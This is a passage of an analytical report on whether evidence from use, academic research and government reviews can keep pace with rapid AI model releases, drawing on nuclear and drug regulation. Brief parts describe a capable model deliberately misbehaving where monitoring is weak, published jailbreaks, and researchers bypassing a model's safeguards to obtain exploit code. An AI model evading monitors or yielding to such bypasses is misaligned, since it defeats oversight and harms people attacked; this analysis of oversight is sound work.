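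To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, its developer needs 3 million uses without a failure. Suppose people use the model 1.2 billion times a week. This is a modest assumption, because ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 would have reached it with two or three uses each. The developer would then need

3,000,000 / 1,200,000,000 × 10,080 minutes ≈ 25 minutes.

Nuclear operators can't learn this fast. To show that serious accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, they need 30,000 reactor-years without one. With the world's little over 400 working power reactors, that would take roughly 70 years, and the evidence would cover a mixture of old and new designs. Showing the same for the AP1000 design alone would take 5,000 years with the six running by 2024.

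The contrast is real, but it overstates AI's advantage because the two targets are so different. A model that fails once in a million uses fails 1,200 times a week at this level of use, or about once every eight minutes. A fleet of 430 reactors that has one accident in 10,000 reactor-years has one about every 23 years. In both examples, the wait is three times the average gap between failures at the rate people will accept. The same is true of any product, however many people use it.

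Heavy use quickly reveals faults that are tolerable even when they happen often, such as bad answers or clumsy refusals, but it can't provide reassurance about failures that must almost never happen anywhere. To show from use alone that its model causes a disaster no more than once a century, a developer would need 300 years without one. More users wouldn't shorten the wait, since they would also create more opportunities for the disaster.

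Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking it into parts. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, which they combine to estimate how often all the failures needed for a meltdown would happen together. An AI developer could make a similar estimate. If a model tries to exceed its instructions in one task out of 10,000, and monitoring misses one such attempt in 1,000, an unnoticed attempt should happen once in 10 million tasks.

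That estimate holds only if the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami cut off the cooling systems and flooded most of the backup generators that should have kept them running. A capable model could deliberately make the two failures coincide by misbehaving mainly where it expects the monitoring to be weak.

### What the 25 minutes take for granted

The calculation holds only if somebody notices every failure, which was roughly true of the sycophantic GPT-4o update but is much less true of errors like a wrong date in a history essay. If users notice and report only one failure in 1,000, the developer needs 1,000 times as many uses to reach the same conclusion, and the wait grows from 25 minutes to 17 and a half days. If they report one in 100,000, the wait is almost five years, far longer than any recent model has stayed in ChatGPT.

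The uses also have to be independent and resemble the uses that people are worried about. A billion requests for help with homework and emails reveal very little about how a model behaves when it runs a chemical plant. If a fault depends on the user, such as a tendency to encourage delusions in people already prone to them, a thousand conversations with one person count as closer to one use than to a thousand. When agents act together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, that is also a single failure, and the number of agents is a poor guide to how often it will happen again.

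Attackers are the clearest exception. They search for requests that get past a model's safeguards rather than using the model at random, and others can copy any that work. A model could go through billions of ordinary uses without a serious failure and then fail thousands of times in the week after someone publishes a jailbreak.

Finally, the model has to stay the same while the uses accumulate. At the assumed rate, a version would get 9.6 billion uses in OpenAI's median interval of 56 days, which is plenty to find even rare faults if they are visible and immediate. But OpenAI also adjusts models between versions, as it did with GPT-5.2, and strictly speaking each adjustment restarts the count. Earlier uses still provide some evidence if the change was small, although test results for one model don't always hold for the next.

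### Harms that take longer than the model's life

A harm that appears only after a year of regular use cannot show up within 174 days, however many people use the model. If 500 million people each use a model for a week, their use adds up to about 9.6 million years, but none of them has used it long enough to experience such a harm. Vioxx's heart risk may also have been slow to appear.

Loneliness, dependence and the loss of a skill could all develop this slowly. Other harms appear late because they come from unnoticed flaws in what the model produced. A programmer might use GPT-5.5 to write part of a payment system, and a thief might find a subtle security flaw in that code three years later. By then the model is gone from ChatGPT and probably from the API, but the code may run for another decade.

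Replacing a model also makes harms that develop slowly harder to trace. According to Tech Dev Notes, when OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model. Someone who started confiding in GPT-5.2 in December 2025 would have moved to GPT-5.5 by June 2026 and to another model in October, perhaps within the same conversation. If that person was lonelier by Christmas, a researcher could not easily tell which model was responsible.

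Researchers may not need to know which version of a model each person used. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer without working out which brand each patient had smoked, because the brands shared whatever did the damage. If people become dependent on chatbots because they are always available and patient, every version will cause the harm, and years of use across the whole product line will count as evidence. Researchers therefore have good reason not to assume they know nothing about a new release. This reasoning works badly for a harm that only some versions cause, because users spend too little time with any one of them.

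Developers could learn more about a model's faults without slowing their releases. They could ask some volunteers to stay on one version for a year while others move to each new one, and compare the two groups. Software companies often hold back an update from a small share of users, though usually for weeks. Developers could also study long-term use through the API, where a company that builds a tutoring service on one model can keep that model for a full school year if it starts soon after the release.

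### How old the models in published research are

Careful research into these questions takes time, and the models change while it is under way. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif searched the medical database PubMed for work on language models from January 2023 to June 2026 and found 11,628 records (*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, 2026). In 5,775 of these, the title or abstract named a model whose release they could date, and they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication.

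The average age of the models researchers studied rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters in the spring of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen months. Some increase was inevitable because there were hardly any old models to study in early 2023, and a model with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 11 quarters. They moved to newer models, but little more than half as fast as needed to keep the average age constant.

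The studies that could best detect harm to patients tested the oldest models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released seven quarters, or 21 months, before the trial was published. The median preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, evaluated a model released one quarter before posting. GPT-5 will have been in the API for about 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down, so a typical trial of a model available for that long would be published after the model was shut down.

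Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials, and only 2.5 per cent used any randomised, controlled or prospective design. Research on medical AI agents, which act with the least supervision, grew fastest, but only seven of its 678 records met that standard.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looks beyond medicine to law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. It compares the ECI score of the model in each paper with that of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests, rather than measuring the model's age. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that is more than eight months of progress, or between four and five typical OpenAI versions.

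However, most papers don't report when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that give the date and include a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, less than three months of progress. The estimated dates may be too late, which would make the frontier look further ahead than it was, or researchers who record the date may also take more care to choose a good model. The smaller figure rests on firmer data, so 10.45 is best quoted alongside it.

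Faster publication would close only part of the gap, because researchers often test a cheap model when a better one from the same company is already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. As Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, nobody has rerun the experiments on newer models, so the gap doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong. The greater danger is that people will misread the results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers tested particular models. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis can't tell that the study used an old, cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

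*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) reports a hand check of 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, or five times OpenAI's median interval between releases. The median was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles, which is slightly longer than Anthropic kept Opus 4 in service. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models already had a successor. Only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

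Iacono chose the studies for variety and audited them alone in two days, with a lot of help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so his figures are weak evidence about research as a whole. His audit is more useful as a set of examples. One paper came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old, so nearly all of the delay must have come from the research, writing and review.

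### Whether trials are slow or study old models by choice

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models in randomised trials mainly to which models researchers choose, not to how long the trials take. They conclude that researchers could change that choice without making trials any shorter. They put each model in a family, such as GPT-4, and call the family discontinued if its developer had released nothing new in it since the start of 2024. Among the 58 trials that named a model, 62 per cent had tested one from a discontinued family, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of current families, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies.

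The paper acknowledges as a weakness that only 22 trials tested a current model family. Given the confidence interval, those trials could have used models about a month and a half older or newer than other studies did. The paper therefore accepts that it can't rule out an effect of trial length.

The measure of age has bigger problems. It counts researchers who began a trial of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and published it in 2025 as having chosen a discontinued family, although the model was current when they chose it and the lag came from the length of the trial.

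The comparison among current families could also hide the effect of how long a study takes. The method treats each study as if it had tested the newest release in the family available when the study appeared, even if the researchers used an older one. A trial that spent 18 months testing an early GPT-4 release would look as current as a preprint that tested the latest one in a week.

The study also counts "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT" as one family, although ChatGPT is a product that has used many different models. A trial whose abstract mentions only ChatGPT apparently counts as a study of a very old model even if it used GPT-5. Trials are especially prone to this misclassification, because only half of those that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, the lowest share of any type of original research.

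It is therefore fairly certain that trials test older models, but the size of the difference is uncertain. One statistical method put it at 4.6 quarters after adjusting for publication date, while another put it at 1.6, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reason for the difference is much less certain. To tell whether researchers chose older models or the models became old before the results were published, someone would have to check which models were available when each of the 58 trials enrolled its first patient, which would take perhaps a week.

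Their advice is sensible whichever explanation is right. Researchers could commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, or treat the model as a replaceable part and test a way of working, such as having a chatbot offer a second opinion on every diagnosis. A one-year trial that switched to each new version would be up to date when it finished. But it would use about six versions, each with roughly a sixth of the patients, so it could easily miss a fault in just one of them.

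### Studies that nobody can repeat

When a developer shuts a model down, other researchers can no longer check earlier findings about it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026 with the retirement dates of the 50 most-mentioned models. In 42 per cent of the 8,931 mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

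Only 3 per cent of the mentions were of models that had already been retired, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. Every paper on GPT-5 falls within the two-year limit, because OpenAI will shut the model down 16 months after releasing it.

The 42 per cent is already too low. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates, OpenAI had not announced when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would leave the API. It has since set the date for January 2027. Those two models account for about 1,440 mentions, and if all of them fell within the two-year limit, the share would rise to

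(3,715 + 1,440) / 8,931 ≈ 58 per cent.

The true figure is somewhere between the two, since papers published before January 2025 don't count. The paper has some inconsistencies, such as giving the number of abstracts as 61,077 in one place and 65,955 in another. It also relied on GPT-4o to find the model names, and humans checked only 50 papers. These problems are unlikely to change the overall result, because it depends mostly on a few very common models whose retirement dates are public.

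Retirement doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the trained parameters of its models and hopes to make old ones available again. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date, though probably few university researchers could afford it. For now, Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases, and it lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the disadvantages. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old models public.

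Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, and storing a copy of the parameters with the paper. This would solve the problem for those studies. But the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and a hospital that uses Claude wants research on the model it uses. Open-weight models made up only 12 per cent of the mentions.

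Losing access to old models matters for safety as well as for academic research. Investigators need the previous model to check whether it would have caused the same incident, and evaluators need a fully assessed older model to compare new versions with. Once a model is retired, only its developer can make these comparisons. Developers could give outside evaluators access to retired models at modest cost, because a few research teams need far less computing power than millions of customers.

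### Which findings outlast the model

A study published after a model has been replaced can still help reveal faults in similar models. The discovery of Vioxx's heart risk led regulators to look harder at similar painkillers. In 2005, after Vioxx had left the market, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw one of them, Bextra, partly because of the same risk.

Iacono suggests sorting claims by how quickly they go out of date. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can or can't do something go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the medical test HealthBench Professional and 15 points higher on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Refusals, speed and cost can change just as quickly, sometimes without a new version. Typical mistakes may persist even when scores improve. Findings about people and institutions, such as how much students trust a chatbot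 or how a clinic reorganises its work around one, often last longest.

This proposal is untested, but most of it is plausible. The part about people needs the most care. Suppose a trial finds that doctors too readily accept wrong diagnoses from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. With a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, they would see fewer errors but might stop checking, so each remaining error could be more dangerous. The tendency to over-trust machines would remain, but the number of patients harmed could rise or fall.

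Findings that a model can do something are also more likely to hold for its successors than findings that it can't. Much of the research that doctors and lawmakers read is about what AI fails to do, and those findings are the most likely to be out of date by the time they read them.

After a model is replaced, the tests run on it remain more useful than their results. The check for sycophancy that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback will be useful for as long as models can flatter people. If researchers publish their questions, patient cases and scoring rules, someone else can repeat the study on the current model in an afternoon, unless the study needs human participants. But developers may then train on the questions, so researchers should keep some of them private.

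## Whether regulators can assess each model in time

Government testers can start earlier than most academic researchers because developers often give them a model before releasing it. Several governments now have specialist bodies for this work. These bodies differ greatly in funding and legal power, and probably none has enough staff to study every new version closely.

### What public bodies can do now

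Testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models under agreements with developers. Neither can demand access to a model or stop a release. The European Union's AI Office can do both, at least in law.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million this year because it includes half of a two-year loan. It reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

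The table compares the three bodies. A dash means no figure.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Legal power over models | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About $80–90 million | More than 100 technical staff | None | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| US CAISI | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan this year | Less than a third of the UK institute's | None | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
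| EU AI Office | – | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Can demand information, test models, order a recall and fine developers | – |

CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if the count began when it made its first agreements with developers in August 2024. It has probably tested fewer than 40 models, because several evaluations may concern the same one. Some of the evaluations covered unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings.

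Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The difference in funding may explain this, but CAISI also does classified work that a developer couldn't describe in public. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, which makes its work hard to judge.

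Congress may give CAISI more money. A House committee has approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies. A bigger budget would help CAISI compete with private salaries, but finding new staff would still take time.

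The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model. A company that follows the Code of Practice submits its report on a new model at about the time of release, so officials may not begin reading the report until the model is public. Many of the office's staff also work on research funding and industrial policy. The office has had these powers for less than four months, too short a time to judge how quickly it can use them.

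The US government has reorganised its oversight of AI since October. On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News reported on 8 November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and that officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

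The centre has kept working during these changes. In late October, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark from a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and gives officials 60 days to put two measures in place.

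One is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they and the government choose together. The public may get the model even later. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models.

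A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ninety days is longer than all but one of OpenAI's release intervals since GPT-5. Thirty days is just over half the company's median interval, and a developer could use that time to finish other work on the model.

Thirty days is enough to rerun a set of automated cyber tests several times, and the NSA can build new ones between models. The order's coverage has larger gaps. It applies only to cyber capabilities, not to a model's honesty or other behaviour, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

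Outsiders can't check how well the framework works. Officials finalised it in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government forced the company to restrict both.

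Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

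According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

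Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on its export-control power to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

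Harvard Law Review doubts that these powers extend that far. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's parameters or code, and Commerce has traditionally not treated that kind of access as an export. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. A company challenged the letter in court on 23 June, after members of Congress had questioned it in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

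Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on a model ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming one. The two actions are legally compatible because the order limits only what officials can do under its section on frontier models. But the licence requirement shows developers that they can face mandatory rules as well as the voluntary system.

Commerce partly lifted the restriction on 26 June, when it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, so Fable 5 was suspended for more than a fifth of its time as the newest model in its line.

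### What officials assessed in those 18 days

Most of the public evidence about the review comes from Anthropic, the company under review. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests of whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

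Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI has not published an assessment confirming this.

Commerce described its work differently. Lutnick said the decision rested on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, this usually means the risk that a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick also said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.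 "Approve" suggests a general review of the model, but the work Anthropic describes concerned one bypass and the fix for it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the original decision and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but that the results had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people close to the president. This explanation is plausible but relies heavily on insiders' accounts.

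The case is poor evidence that a government can assess a frontier model in 18 days. US officials, the UK institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The later work answered a narrow question, and Anthropic gave its answer on the first evening, saying that other public models could find the same flaws. The government still had to check that claim, but nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model.

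Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the bypass is to find. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale could save regulators a lot of time, though companies have an interest in writing one that rarely leads to a recall.

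Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a few government-approved partners. Gold reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the long-term default. Developers may not regard such requests as voluntary after seeing a competitor lose its best model overnight.

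### How many models would be under review at once

A regulator that wants to review every model needs to know how many it will have under review at once. In the long run, the average is the number of models that arrive per month multiplied by the average review time in months. Similarly, a hospital's average number of patients is its daily admissions multiplied by the average stay in days.

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models from four companies between the start of 2026 and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. That period is 46 weeks long, so the arrival rate is

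44 / 46 ≈ 0.96 models a week.

With an eight-week review, the number under review would be

0.96 × 8 ≈ 7.7.

The count is about right for what it includes. Amar Ujala names all 14 OpenAI models and all 11 from Google. It doesn't name Anthropic's 12, but the company's five Opus and three Fable releases this year account for eight of them. Meta's seven are harder to verify. The total includes small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and leaves out every other developer, including xAI and all the Chinese companies.

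Reviewing only flagships would cut the work by more than half. OpenAI has released six flagships this year if GPT-5.3-Codex counts, and Anthropic has released six if Fable replaces Opus as its top line from June. Google and Meta might add five between them, depending on which Gemini 4 and Muse models qualify, for a total of about 17. The table shows how much the number of reviews depends on which models are included. Its last row assumes that each of the four companies releases one new generation a year.

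| What the regulator reviews | Models a year | At once, 30-day review | At once, 8-week review | At once, 6-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models in the count | 50 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 25 |
| Flagships only | 19 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 10 |
| New generations only | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |

If a regulator reviewed every model and took ten months for each, the time the FDA normally allows for a new drug, it would have more than 40 cases open at once.

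If each review occupies five people full time for eight weeks, reviewing every model would take about 38 people, and reviewing only the flagships would take 15. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing or building tests, so it could probably review the flagships but not every model. The UK institute would have enough staff to try reviewing every model if it gave up most of its research.

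In busy periods, the regulator would also have more reviews open than its average of about eight. Amar Ujala counts 12 releases in the six weeks from 7 October. If each eight-week review had started on the day of release, all 12 would still have been open on 18 November, along with the review of GPT-6.1 Sol from late September, making at least 13.

A regulator that can handle only three eight-week reviews at a time would finish one about every 19 days, while a new model arrives about once a week. After a year, about 30 models would be waiting for review, and their developers would already have replaced most of them. If testing were voluntary, the backlog would be less visible because developers would release their models without a review.

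The arithmetic probably overstates the work in one respect, because reviews of similar models can share tests, and rerunning automated tests takes little effort. A smaller model also seldom has a dangerous ability that its company's flagship lacks, so regulators could reasonably check it only briefly. They would still have to examine its behaviour and safeguards, which may be worse than the flagship's.

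### Laws that work by the year

Illinois's annual audits are due to start in 2028. At OpenAI's recent pace, each would span

365 / 56 ≈ 6.5 versions,

or about five at the Opus pace. An auditor who examined the year's first version in December would be looking at a model that the developer had already replaced several times and perhaps removed from its main product. A yearly audit is much better suited to checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures each time, which is closer to regulating the developer than the model.

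California requires some reports when certain events happen, rather than on fixed dates. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, a period in which OpenAI releases one or two versions. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

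New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $3 million for repeated violations.

Duties like these keep pace with releases because each new model requires another report. But the developer does nearly all the work. Neither state has to check a report before people start using the model, and neither law requires approval for a release. A developer could easily retire a model before anyone in government noticed that the report on it was misleading.

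Writing the rules takes much longer than applying them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Enforcement of those rules began more than five years after the proposal. At OpenAI's present median interval between releases, that is enough time for about 34 versions. Lawmakers can leave capability thresholds to an agency that can change them quickly, as Trump's order does with the NSA, since choosing better thresholds themselves would not fix the delay.

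Even the scientific advice that governments share has been hard to keep current on a yearly cycle. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on advanced AI for about 30 countries. Its experts finished writing the first edition in early December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 later that month, and Bengio had to add a note about the model's results before publication in January 2025. The experts then issued an update on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November, before the second edition came out in February 2026. Short updates work well for a report that summarises evidence, but they would help a regulator less, because someone still has to test the new model.

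### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. With this arrangement, the number of evaluators needed depends on the number of companies and hardly at all on the number of releases. For example, six evaluators at each of five companies would total 30, whether those companies released 20 models a year or 50.

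Both companies have since started. METR's researchers at Anthropic have the same access as Anthropic's own employees, while OpenAI's agreements with four groups are for narrower projects. Apollo's four-month project would span about two OpenAI versions, and Transluce's six-week project may include at most one release.

Embedded evaluators see more than a government tester who is given only the finished model, but the arrangement is a much weaker form of regulation. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and can presumably decline to renew their agreements. No law requires the evaluators to report their findings to a public body, and they have no power to delay a release. If they think a model is dangerous, they can object inside the company or, within the limits of their agreements, in public.

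The White House accord of 29 September adds little enforcement power. Its signatories agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises.

Governments could give embedded evaluators more authority, similar to that of bank examiners. US regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, where the examiners can demand records and report to an agency that can order changes. Anthropic has offered to have its technical staff work beside government evaluators during pre-release tests, and to provide computing power for the evaluators' research. CAISI could start by placing a few people in each large developer under its existing voluntary agreements, but it would need a new law to keep them there if a company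 wanted them to leave.

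## What slower releases would cost and whether they are possible

Any review that holds back dangerous models also delays useful ones. The harm from delay is easiest to measure for drugs, because different countries have approved the same drug at different times. Economists and doctors have argued over the results since the 1970s.

### What slow drug approval cost

Thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence until reports of the harm arrived from abroad. In 1962, Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

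The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drugs. He assumed that the law caused most of the fall. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that drug research had also become much less productive in Britain, though the drop was smaller there. The law was therefore probably only part of the cause.

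William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He found nearly four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. He estimated that one of the Britain-only drugs, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Safer drugs of the same type do prevent deaths after heart attacks, but the FDA approved none for that purpose until 1981. The delay therefore probably led to many deaths, even though Americans were better off without practolol.

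In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while being stricter than other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. His estimates appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, and estimates like these depend heavily on a few important drugs. Still, his lowest estimate of deaths is more than twice his highest estimate of lives saved, so a small error wouldn't reverse his conclusion.

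### What happened when approval got faster

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. The estimate of years lost leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

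Safety problems became somewhat more common. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the law, following them for up to 16 years of use. They estimated that 21.2 per cent of the earlier drugs were withdrawn or received the FDA's most serious type of warning, compared with 26.7 per cent of the later ones. Better monitoring may explain part of the increase.

Deadline pressure may do more damage than speed itself. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the result. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 among 222 treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. But those the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, perhaps because reviewers can decide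 quickly when the evidence is clear.

Approving drugs on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, has had worse results. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that later trials had confirmed a benefit to patients for only 20 of 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 2013 to 2017.

### How far licensing explains slow reactors

Building reactors slowly probably causes deaths too, because coal plants often supply the power instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. Experts disagree about how far regulators are responsible for the reactors that were never built.

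The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, after inflation. He wrote that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant by 41 per cent and the length of piping by 50 per cent. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed less of the increase to regulation. They found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the growing cost of containment buildings.

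These explanations overlap, because when a rule changes halfway through construction, workers also sit idle while engineers redraw the plans. But licensing can't be the whole explanation, since the AP1000 at Sanmen, which had a different regulator, was also slow to build.

### What this means for AI

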